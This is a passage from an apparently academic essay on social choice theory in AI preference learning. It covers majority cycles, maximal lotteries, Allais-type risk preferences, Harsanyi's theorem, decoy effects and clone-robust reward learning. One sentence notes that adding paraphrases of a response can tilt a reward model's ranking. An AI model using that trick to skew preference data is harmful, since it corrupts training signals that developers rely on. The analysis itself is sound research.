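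Another argument for maximal lotteries doesn't depend on cycles. Comparisons don't show how much people care, so any rule that uses them can miss the option with the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues report worst-case limits on this loss for annotators who follow the noisy-choice model, with utilities between 0 and 1. When β, the measure of how reliably people choose what they prefer, is large, the best option can have up to about β/2 times the average utility of the maximal lottery. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller factor. For standard reward learning, the worst-case factor is at least about β and might be as high as a multiple of β². These results cover only worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning does better on typical data.

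### What a mix costs

If the options can't be divided, using a mix means choosing answers at random, so two families who ask the hospital's chatbot the same question might get different advice. That seems acceptable when they ask for a bedtime story, but not when they ask when to stop a treatment. The mix is also unbeaten only before the draw. The lottery gives each side a fair chance, but whichever option it picks, a majority would prefer another. If it picks C, for example, 55 of the 100 delegates would rather have B, just as they would if the system had chosen C outright.

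The rule also relies on strong assumptions about how people compare mixes. For example, it assumes that the 25 delegates who rank the budgets A, B, C, D would prefer a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain, because the gamble will probably give them something better than B. But a delegate who thinks A is slightly better than B and that C would be a disaster would surely refuse the gamble. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their rule doesn't account for how strong each person's preferences are. When the mix divides money, it also matters that the rule doesn't allow for diminishing returns or for departments that depend on each other, or for cases like a hospital, where paying for two thirds of the building may provide much less than two thirds of the benefit.

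Under the same assumption, even people with consistent rankings have cyclic preferences. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C, D would have to prefer C for certain to a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, prefer that gamble to one with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D, and prefer this last gamble to C. So the theorem avoids Arrow's result partly by assuming that everyone has cyclic preferences over gambles. Brandl and Brandt say that Butler and Pogrebna's experiment found significant evidence for such preferences, but, as the previous section explained, the paradox behind those gambles didn't account for most of the cycles.

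A mix is easiest to defend when the system can divide time or money, or when it answers the same kind of question many times and no single answer matters much. The nurse's rota fits this description. For a single decision with serious consequences, it would be better for the system to tell people that majority preferences conflict and let someone accountable choose.

### How often do majority cycles arise?

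Some of the strongest claims that cycles are common are mathematical. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can agree with every majority only if there are no majority cycles. They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of *responses* grows. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this result as being about a growing number of annotators.

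With only three responses, cycles are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of all possible ways to divide people among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. If everyone ranks three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three annotators and rises only to about 8.8% with an unlimited number. More responses create more opportunities for cycles. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so with three annotators ranking at random, we would expect six or seven of them to be cyclic.

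Adding annotators can even remove cycles. In the more general version of the model, each response has a weight, and annotators tend to rank responses with higher weights higher. If the list is fixed and the weights all differ, the majority among enough annotators will follow the weights. The theorem therefore applies best to long lists that a few people have judged. It also requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, which excludes responses far worse than the rest, such as gibberish that all real annotators would reject.

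A cycle among poor responses does little harm if another response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of having such a winner also falls towards zero as the number of responses grows, but more slowly. With three annotators, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a list 100 times as long has about a tenth of the chance.

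Data from real users look more orderly. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Among the models it selected, GPT-4 beat every other by majority, although some stricter consistency conditions failed. However, this result compares models across many prompts, and averaging could hide cycles among the responses to any one prompt.

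Cycles seem easier to find when the "voters" are criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, using six measures that included accuracy, running time and length of output. For every possible set of three measures, it compared each pair of models by majority vote. In 51 subjects, at least one set produced a cycle. A search this thorough will find cycles even if most sets don't produce any, and a fast but inaccurate model is bound to do well on some measures and badly on others. Still, the result is relevant to any system that combines separate judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

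AI judges now supply some of the labels that used to come from people, and their preferences can also be cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had AI models compare long answers to questions, and found cycles within each model's own judgments in 4.7% of the cases it could test for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. More capable models may produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models. Some of this correlation came from models that tend to pick whichever option is in a particular position. Without those models the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation fell to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant.

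None of these figures measures how often majority preferences cycle among responses to the same prompt, which is what matters most for RLHF. Much feedback data can't show this, because each prompt has only two responses or each pair has only one annotator. A developer could measure it by asking several people to compare every pair among five responses to the same prompt, which takes ten comparisons per person. If one response beats all the others, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries will all choose it, though a standard reward model may not. If there is no such response, the developer can check the margins before deciding whether to override a majority or give a mix of answers.

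## What if people do not treat risk as expected utility theory requires?

Rules based on pairwise majorities ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. A system that takes strength into account usually measures it from people's choices among gambles. As the first section explained, this works only if those choices satisfy the independence axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom.

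### The Allais choices

The prizes are in francs. The first choice is between these options:

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between these:

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A because they don't want to risk losing a certain fortune. They then choose D because 10% and 11% seem about the same and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 1, and 500 million a utility of x. If someone maximises expected utility and prefers A to B, then 1 > 0.10x + 0.89, so x is less than 1.1. But if they also prefer D to C, then 0.10x > 0.11, so x is more than 1.1.

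The statistician Leonard Savage made the conflict easier to see by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets (prizes in millions):

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 89 tickets, A and B both pay 100 million, and C and D both pay nothing. The independence axiom implies that outcomes two options share should not affect which one a person prefers. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

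The patient in the first section who switched to a riskier treatment during a shortage showed a closely related pattern called the common ratio effect.

### How common is the pattern?

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". The paradox is most likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present the gambles as plain lists of probabilities.

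A study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include, shows how much the prizes matter. In a sample of the Dutch population, 34% of people chose A and D when the prizes were imaginary millions, and 16% chose the opposite pair, B and C. With real prizes of up to about $28, these figures fell to 19% and 7%. Among students in a laboratory with the same real prizes, they were 7% and 1%.

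Whether people show Allais's pattern also depends on the probabilities used. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, compared the 34 earlier experiments that had used Allais's own probabilities with the 47 that hadn't. The share of people with Allais's pattern was 17 percentage points higher than the share with the opposite pattern in the experiments with his probabilities, but 3 points lower in the others. The researchers then tested 20 combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people, and again found Allais's pattern near his original probabilities and the opposite pattern across much of the rest of the range.

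Some of the pattern could be noise, since people who choose carelessly sometimes pick A and D by accident. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, checked this with the timing method they had used on cyclic preferences. They had 115 students make each choice 11 times. In two of three Allais-type problems, more students really preferred the riskier gamble when neither option was certain (52% against 37%, and 53% against 34%). The third showed no significant difference.

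Researchers also disagree about the common ratio effect. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuations can be misleading too. They apply a stricter test to choices, counting the effect only if most people take the safe option in one problem and the risky option in the other. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7% show its opposite.

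A designer therefore can't assume that people maximise expected utility, or that they all depart from it in the same direction. Decisions about surgery probably resemble the experiments on imaginary millions more than those on $28, but the largest real prize in the data that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected was worth only about $1,700.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities rests on a theorem he proved in 1955. Society's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utility functions, plus a constant, if three conditions hold:

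- Every individual maximises expected utility.
- Society, meaning here the ranking that the system acts on, maximises expected utility too.
- Society respects unanimity: if everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does society, and if everyone is indifferent, society is indifferent.

To see why, imagine a society of one patient and one nurse, and write their utilities as a pair. Suppose society gives (0, 0) a utility of 0, (1, 0) a utility of 3 and (0, 1) a utility of 2. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each person an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and getting (½, ½) for certain, and society must be too. Since society maximises expected utility, the toss has a social utility of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The social utility of (½, ½) must therefore also be 2.5, which is 3 × ½ + 2 × ½.

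The same reasoning covers other outcomes. Unanimity makes society's utility depend only on the individuals' utilities. Mixing two gambles averages society's utility and each individual's utility in the same proportions. The only functions that preserve all such averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

The theorem doesn't explain where the weights of 3 and 2 come from. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scales of people's utilities are meaningful. For example, doubling all the patient's utilities and halving the patient's weight would change nothing. Brandl and Brandt add that the weights may depend on what people prefer, because the theorem applies to only one set of preferences at a time. A later section covers how to set the weights.

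The utilities may also fail to measure how well off people are. They come from choices among gambles, so they reflect a person's caution as well as how good each outcome is for them. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised this objection against reading the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism, and *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) discusses it.

### When everybody has the Allais pattern

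Suppose a donor offers the hospital's staff a choice of lotteries, and all of them will receive the same payout. Everyone prefers A to B and D to C. Their interests don't conflict, so the weights make no difference. If the system respects these unanimous preferences, it must also prefer A to B and D to C, and we have seen that no utility function allows this. The system must either override the whole staff or stop maximising expected utility.

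When people share the same preferences as well as the same outcomes, the system can simply copy them. It's harder when outcomes differ. Suppose the system can score how good each outcome is for each person on a common scale from 0 to 10, and has two plans:

- X: toss a coin. On heads the patient gets 10 and the nurse gets 0, and on tails the reverse.
- Y: the patient and the nurse each get 4 for certain.

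Both people are cautious, so they prefer Y. But X produces a total of 10 whichever way the coin lands, while Y produces 8. A system that ranks outcomes by total welfare will therefore choose X against both people's wishes. Pietro Cibinel argues that, given plausible assumptions, anyone who aims to promote welfare will sometimes override unanimous preferences in this way, even when everyone is rational and cares only about their own welfare.

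Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves a related result for gambles whose probabilities nobody knows. He allows for many kinds of preferences, including those of people who dislike unknown odds. Apart from unanimity, his main condition is monotonicity, which requires the system to prefer a plan that turns out at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. He shows that if people's tastes differ enough, the system can meet both conditions only if everyone maximises expected utility and assigns the same probabilities. Roughly, unanimity requires the system to evaluate each person separately, monotonicity requires it to evaluate each situation separately, and it can do both only by adding up values across people and situations. Zuber keeps the independence axiom for known probabilities, so his theorem doesn't cover Allais's own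 choices.

### Correcting people's choices

A designer can treat the Allais pattern as a mistake and act on the preferences people would have without it. Savage first chose A and D, then switched from D to C after thinking about the tickets. But many people don't think they have made a mistake. Of the people Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, 52% intentionally broke at least one standard axiom of choice under risk, and 24% did so only by mistake.

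Even if the pattern is a mistake, the system must decide which of the two choices was wrong. Choosing A implies that 500 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much as 100 million, while choosing D implies that it is worth more than that. If the system trusts the first choice, it will give the person C instead of D, and if it trusts the second, it will give them B instead of A. Either way, the system respects unanimity only among corrected preferences, and everyone may disagree with the correction.

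### Letting society share people's attitudes to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this kind of caution can be rational. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r reflects the person's attitude to risk. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p². A coin toss between 10 and 0 is then worth (½)² × 10 = 2.5. This is less than 4, which is why the patient and the nurse prefer Y.

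The same function can produce Allais's pattern. If nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the four options are worth:

- A: 1.
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

If the system adopts this function too, it will make the choices the staff want. But when outcomes differ between people, its designers must decide where to apply the function. If the system applies it to total welfare, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 8, so the system picks X even though both people prefer Y. If it applies the function to each person's prospects and then adds up the results, X is worth 5 and Y is worth 8, so it picks Y, as both people prefer, even though Y will have the lower total whichever way the coin lands.

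People also differ in how cautious they are, so the system needs a rule for choosing r. Buchak favours being cautious by default when choosing for others, but this default is of little use if those people are known to be willing to take risks.

Giving up independence can also make plans unstable. Suppose the system has chosen A in the first problem and D in the second, and then learns only that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11. In both problems, the choice is now between 100 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. If the system prefers the certain prize, it will want to abandon D, and if it prefers the gamble, it will want to abandon A. A system that schedules operations months ahead would have to commit to some plans it would later prefer to change.

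### Respecting unanimity only where there is no risk

In 2010, the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed limiting unanimity instead. People who face a risk may all accept it because none of them knows who will lose, while an observer may know in advance how unequal the final outcome will be. Under his proposal, society respects unanimity when there is no risk, and also when everyone will share the same outcome. Respecting it in the second case would bring back the Allais pattern for the staff's lottery, so a system that must maximise expected utility has to drop that part of the proposal.

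Such a system can score each final outcome, taking inequality into account, and choose the plan with the highest expected score. It will choose Y if it gives a lower score to an outcome where one person gets 10 and the other gets 0 than to one where each gets 4. But the choice depends on the system's scores, so people's own caution no longer guarantees that the system will avoid a gamble, even one that every patient in a ward refuses.

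In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Zuber and Fleurbaey (2022) show that no rule can be rational, respect individual preferences, and also ignore people's attitudes to risk when a choice involves no risk. Suppose two patients are in the same middling health, but their choices between gambles imply a utility of 0.9 for the cautious patient and 0.5 for the bold one. A system that gives priority to whoever has the lower utility would treat the bold patient first, even though the decision involves no risk.

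### Generalising the theorem

McCarthy and colleagues keep much of Harsanyi's theorem without requiring individuals' or society's preferences to follow expected utility theory. They start with one ranking of prospects, where a prospect gives a person's chances of reaching various levels of welfare. This ranking may violate independence and may even be incomplete. Given some weak conditions related to unanimity and impartiality, it determines a unique ranking for society.

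The method resembles Harsanyi's earlier argument, from 1953, about an impartial observer. To compare two plans, the system evaluates each plan as if the system had an equal chance of being each person affected, and applies the one ranking to the resulting prospects. If that ranking uses r(p) = p², plan X is worth 2.5 and plan Y 4, so the system chooses Y, which both people prefer.

But the method can also reject a plan that everyone prefers. Suppose the patient and the nurse are both at 5. A plan would raise the patient to 5.1 for certain and give the nurse an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 0. The nurse's prospect is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so both want the plan. Under the plan, someone with an equal chance of being either person has a 10% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 5.1 and a 40% chance of 10. That prospect is worth 0.9² × 5.1 + 0.4² × 4.9, or about 4.9, which is less than the current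 5, so the system rejects the plan.

No choice of r could remove this flaw, because McCarthy and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, fully respecting unanimity is essentially equivalent to satisfying independence. The method also applies one ranking of prospects to everybody, even if their attitudes to risk differ, and assumes that the system can compare welfare between people. Brandl and Brandt's rule for mixes also does not require independence, but the rule cannot be derived from unanimity alone.

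The best approach depends on the decision. When a treatment affects only one patient, the system can follow that patient's own attitude to risk, since there are no other preferences to combine. When everyone will share the same outcome and knows the odds, as with the staff's lottery, overriding a unanimous choice wouldn't protect any of them from the others. It seems better to copy their choice, even though the system may have to commit to it in advance. The case for overriding people is stronger when their agreement will leave some of them much worse off than others.

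### A coin toss for the last bed

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 for a different reason. Suppose two patients have an equal need for the last intensive-care bed. If their weights are equal, giving the bed to the first patient is as good as giving it to the second. The independence axiom then implies that a coin toss between these outcomes is no better than giving the bed to the first patient outright. But most people think the toss is fairer, because it gives the second patient a chance. Diamond concluded that society should not have to satisfy independence, even if individuals should.

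A system could reward this kind of fairness by multiplying people's expected utilities instead of adding them. If getting the bed is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼ and giving one person the bed outright scores 1 × 0 = 0. This rule respects unanimity, but it doesn't maximise expected utility.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society should meet higher standards of rationality than those who act for themselves, so welfare economists are not exempt from expected utility theory. His defenders can add that a coin toss often has good effects that the theorem already covers, such as preventing favouritism and perhaps leaving the losing patient's family less bitter.

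That explains the value of many real lotteries, but it doesn't fully answer Diamond, because the toss still seems fairer when nobody will ever learn how the hospital decided. To keep the theorem, one can follow Broome's approach to Maurice's holidays and treat losing a fair toss as a different outcome from being passed over. Under the theorem, society's utility depends only on individuals' utilities, so it can reflect that difference only if at least one person's utility does. If the patients care only about getting the bed, the theorem still rules out valuing the toss for its fairness.

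Diamond's view has its own problem with changing plans. Once the coin has landed in the first patient's favour, the system is about to give that patient the bed outright, which it had considered worse than a toss. It would seem to have a reason to toss again, and to keep tossing for ever. The economist Mark Machina answered with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she refuses, because that child has already had a fair chance. A hospital system could also refuse, but only if it recorded past chances and took them into account.

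### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People can also agree on a gamble because they disagree about the odds. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each believes he will probably win. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel and prefers it to walking away. But they can't both be right about the odds, and since one man will win and the other will lose, their utilities will add up to −4 whatever the true odds are.

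Two hospital department heads might agree to a contest in which the winner gets the whole equipment budget. If each is sure of winning, both will vote for it, though the loser may have to close beds.

Such cases affect Harsanyi's theorem even when everyone maximises expected utility. Zuber notes that earlier work had shown that when people differ in both their tastes and their beliefs, society can't generally maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require society to respect unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society then uses a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, society would give each gentleman a 50% chance of winning and oppose the duel.

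Averaging makes less sense for an AI system that knows more than the people it serves. If it has studied the last 50 budget contests, it has no reason to give the heads' guesses as much weight as the record. It can show them the record and ask again, and once they accept the same odds, at least one of them will probably withdraw. If there isn't time to ask, it can predict what each would prefer given the better estimate, which is a form of idealised preference. The calculation then uses the same beliefs for everyone, which removes this obstacle to applying Harsanyi's theorem. The Allais pattern would remain, because it arises even when everyone knows the odds.

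But the system's estimate could be wrong, and two people may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. In 2014, Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to know the true odds. It accepts a unanimous agreement only if everyone involved would gain under some single estimate of the probabilities. The duel fails because the first gentleman gains only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second gains only if that chance is below 1/6.

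Other agreements pass the test even though the parties' beliefs conflict. Suppose two wards agree to buy a generator, one because it expects storms and the other because it expects a strike at the power station. The agreement passes because both wards gain under a single estimate that makes both events likely. Passing doesn't mean that either event is likely, so a system with a good forecast should still share it with the wards before they spend the money.

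## What if a preference depends on the other options or on other issues?

The surgeon in the first section preferred one of two visiting timetables, then switched to the other when someone added a third. No risk was involved, so a theory of gambles can't explain the switch. The surgeon's preference depended on the menu, the list of available options. The patient who wants night visitors only in a single room presents a different problem, which needs a different solution, because that preference depends on another part of the same outcome, whatever else is on the menu.

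### Decoys

The best-known example of menu dependence is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. A decoy is clearly worse than one option, the target, but not clearly worse than another, the competitor. Few people pick the decoy, but adding it can make people more likely to pick the target.

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) offered 507 people a choice between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. When the odds appeared as numbers, 14% took the riskier gamble without a decoy, and 28% took it when they were also shown a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. The decoy had little effect when a shaded wheel showed the odds. In that case, 24% took the riskier gamble without the decoy and 26% took it with the decoy.

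The same researchers ran 19 studies with more natural options, such as fruit, soft drinks and photographs of hotel rooms, and found no decoy effect in any of them. Sometimes the decoy seemed to put people off the target. When the list included a product called Duck Fart Spring Water, the share choosing Volvic spring water fell from 70% to 52%.

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the effect under more conditions in a larger experiment, published as *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. About 2,000 people chose among three versions of everyday products, such as laptops and paper towels. The decoy resembled each of the two main options equally often, so without an effect people should have chosen the target and the competitor about equally. In many cases, they chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was significant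 in 23 of the 24 combinations of format, layout and order, though it was weaker with bar charts than with numbers. It was less consistent for the three products with newly designed ratings, where it was significant in only 11 of the 24 combinations.

The two sets of results are compatible because Hasan and colleagues described every product by two ratings, shown as numbers or bars. Decoys are probably a bigger concern for a hospital that asks patients to choose between wards by their star ratings than for one that shows them the wards.

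### Why one score per option fails

A model that gives each option a fixed score r usually predicts that people choose an option with probability e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the options offered. Adding a decoy increases the sum but doesn't change the target's own term, so the target's predicted share must fall. The model therefore can't predict a rise in the target's share from 14% to 28%, whatever score it gives the decoy.

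Differences between people's rankings can't explain the decoy effect. If everyone picks their favourite from their own fixed ranking, adding an option can reduce the number of people who choose an existing option but can't increase it. Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, call this condition regularity, and the decoy effect violates it.

Fixed scores also fail with synonyms, for a different reason. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet when half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. "Dog" and "cat" get equal scores, and "feline" must get the same score as "cat". When all three are options, the model predicts that only a third of people will choose "dog", although half still prefer dogs. A model with two groups of people, each with fixed preferences, would predict this correctly, but it still couldn't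 produce a decoy effect.

Psychologists have models in which a person's choice depends on the other options available. Hasan and colleagues describe one that compares each option with every other and gives more weight to comparisons between similar options. Adding a decoy that is similar to the target but clearly worse therefore makes the target more likely to be chosen. A system could use such a model to predict what people will choose from each set of options, but it would still need to decide whether the choice with the decoy or the choice without it reflects what they want.

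### When the menu should matter

In the 1990s Amartya Sen argued that some menu dependence is sensible. It can come from good manners, as it did when Erna wouldn't take the last apple in the bowl.

People can also learn something from a menu. In one of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you in for tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you may well go home. You like tea as much as before, but you have learned something about your host.

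A system can represent Erna's preference by describing the options more fully, as Broome did with Maurice's holidays, and recording whether a piece of fruit is the last one. For the tea example, the system needs to model what people learn from a menu. Both methods take more work than storing one score per option, but neither requires treating the person as irrational.

The hospital could find out which explanation fits the surgeon. Perhaps the third timetable included evening visits, and the surgeon inferred that the hospital was willing to pay for evening porters. The system can test this by giving the surgeon that news while offering only the two original timetables. If the surgeon still switches, the news was the reason. If the surgeon switches only when a plainly worse timetable is included, a decoy effect is more likely, and it would be sensible to show the surgeon both choices and ask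 which one to keep.

### Splitting one option in two

A group's choice can depend on which options are listed, even when no individual's ranking does. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a group is deciding where to have dinner, and 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Nobody cares much about the floor, but 26% rank the first floor highest and 26% the second. If the option with the most first-place votes wins, the group now goes to the Indian restaurant, which has 48%.

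Arrow's theorem implies that rules based on rankings can't avoid every effect of this kind. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a more modest requirement, independence of clones. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and adding or removing a clone should not change whether an option that isn't a clone wins. Instant runoff meets this requirement. In the restaurant example, it eliminates one floor, whose supporters move to the other, and the Chinese restaurant wins with 52%. Ranked pairs also meets it, with suitable tie-breaking, but it is violated by the Borda rule, which standard reward learning follows.

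Xu and colleagues showed that the same vote-splitting can reverse the preference a reward model learns. They asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. Simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training question offered one answer from each model, the reward model learned to score GPT-4's answers higher and predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When each question offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, each GPT-4 answer was picked only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The reward model then learned to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

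### Where near-duplicates come from

Elections rarely have exact clones, but a language model that writes the options routinely produces near-clones. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. If developers sample ten answers to a question, seven may make the same point in different words or order. The number of versions then reflects how the developers sampled and filtered the answers at least as much as what anyone prefers.

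Some ideas can also be worded in more ways than others. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short idea with 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer a longer one with 100. Xu and colleagues consider a method called inclusive learning, which is meant to produce each idea in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. When people compare a wording of each idea, they choose the short idea 60% of the time, so the method makes each of its wordings 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the longer idea. The short idea's 10 wordings then have a total weight of 15, against 100 for the longer idea, so the model produces the short idea 15/115, or 13%, of the time.

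Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that ordinary pairwise reward learning has a related problem. They require that adding a response very close to an existing one should hardly change anybody's scores, and show that the standard method fails even when the new response is an exact copy. In their example, 64% of people prefer A to B, 64% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. Adding a copy of C changes the average win rates like this:

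| Response | Average win rate with A, B and C | With a second copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 46% | 47% |

B now has the highest score because B usually beats C and there are two versions of C, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Someone who wanted B to win could get this result by adding many paraphrases of C to the dataset, without faking any judgements.

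The choice of comparisons also matters when AI judges replace people. Developers often save time by having a judge compare every answer with one fixed reference answer. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of reference affected the results as much as the choice of judge, and often more. The correlation with human judgements was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best reference than with the worst, depending on the judge.

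### Giving similar answers less weight

Developers can merge exact copies before training. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. If this space is a square with responses at the bottom-left, bottom-right and top-right corners, their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If a fourth response is added on the top edge, a tenth of the way from the top-right corner to the top-left, it and the top-right response get 42% between them, while the bottom-left response gets 34% and the bottom-right 24%. In the example with A, B and C, if the two copies of C share its old weight, A wins again.

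The researchers prove that this method keeps the scores stable when near-copies are added, if people's preferences change smoothly with distance. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris, using an AI model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores stayed roughly the same. They designed the example to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-copies distort real reward models.

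The remedy requires someone to define which responses are close. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on how the system turns text into points, how it measures distance, and which space it counts as possible. For example, "take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" differ by only one word, but a measure that treated them as near-copies would be dangerous. The weights can also favour bizarre answers, because an answer that resembles nothing else may have a large region to itself. A reasonable check would be to train with several measures of distance and have people review any responses whose rank changes.

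Switching to a voting rule that is immune to exact clones doesn't fully solve the problem. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, gives an example that works with 101 voters. Fifty rank the options A, B, C, fifty rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. A beats each of the others by 51 to 50. All but one of the voters rank A and B next to each other, which makes them near-clones, yet if A withdrew, C would beat B by 51 to 50. With four or more options, one of two near-clones can win under instant runoff or ranked pairs even though neither would win if the other withdrew. Maximal lotteries can also change when a near-copy is added, according to Halpern and colleagues, even though exact copies don't affect them.

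These are worst cases that depend on narrow margins. In data from Scottish elections, figure-skating contests and small deliberating groups, Delemazure found that the closer two options were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the result, especially under rules that are immune to exact clones. So such a rule still seems better than the Borda rule when many answers are similar.

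### Voting on one issue at a time

A hospital's decisions also affect one another, so people's preferences about them are often not separable: whether someone wants an item can depend on the rest of the package. Suppose the hospital is considering three new services, and the patient, the nurse and the surgeon each have a favourite package:

| | Scanner | Night clinic | Roof garden |
|---|---|---|---|
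| Patient | no | yes | yes |
| Nurse | yes | yes | no |
| Surgeon | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

If the system takes a separate vote on each service, all three pass by two votes to one. But everyone knows the hospital has enough staff for only two, and all three people think opening three understaffed services would be the worst result. In 1998, Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker named this kind of outcome the paradox of multiple elections.

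The people in this example don't have separable preferences, because each would welcome a service only while the hospital can still staff it. Separability would make the separate votes easier to answer, but it wouldn't guarantee a good package. *Aggregation* notes that, with separable preferences, voting issue by issue can be inefficient even when it gives people no reason to lie. Suppose staffing isn't a problem, and each person gains 1 from each of the two services they want and loses 3 from the other one, perhaps because of the noise. The votes are the same, but the full package leaves each person with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so all three would rather have no new services.

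People could instead vote on one service at a time and hear each result before the next vote. When staffing is the problem and the vote on the garden comes last, the scanner and the clinic pass, everyone then rejects the garden, and the nurse gets their favourite package. If the vote on the clinic comes last, the surgeon gets theirs. This avoids the worst result, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order. Since there are only eight possible packages, it would be better to ask people to rank them.

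### Recording what depends on what

Ranking packages soon becomes impractical as the number of issues grows. Craig Boutilier and other computer scientists introduced a more compact method in 1999, the conditional preference network. It draws an arrow from one issue to another when a person's preference on the second depends on the outcome of the first. For each issue, it then records what the person prefers in each relevant situation, other things being equal. One patient's network might contain these entries:

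| Issue | Situation | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Room | any | single over shared |
| Night visitors | single room | visitors over none |
| Night visitors | shared room | none over visitors |
| Television | any | television over none |

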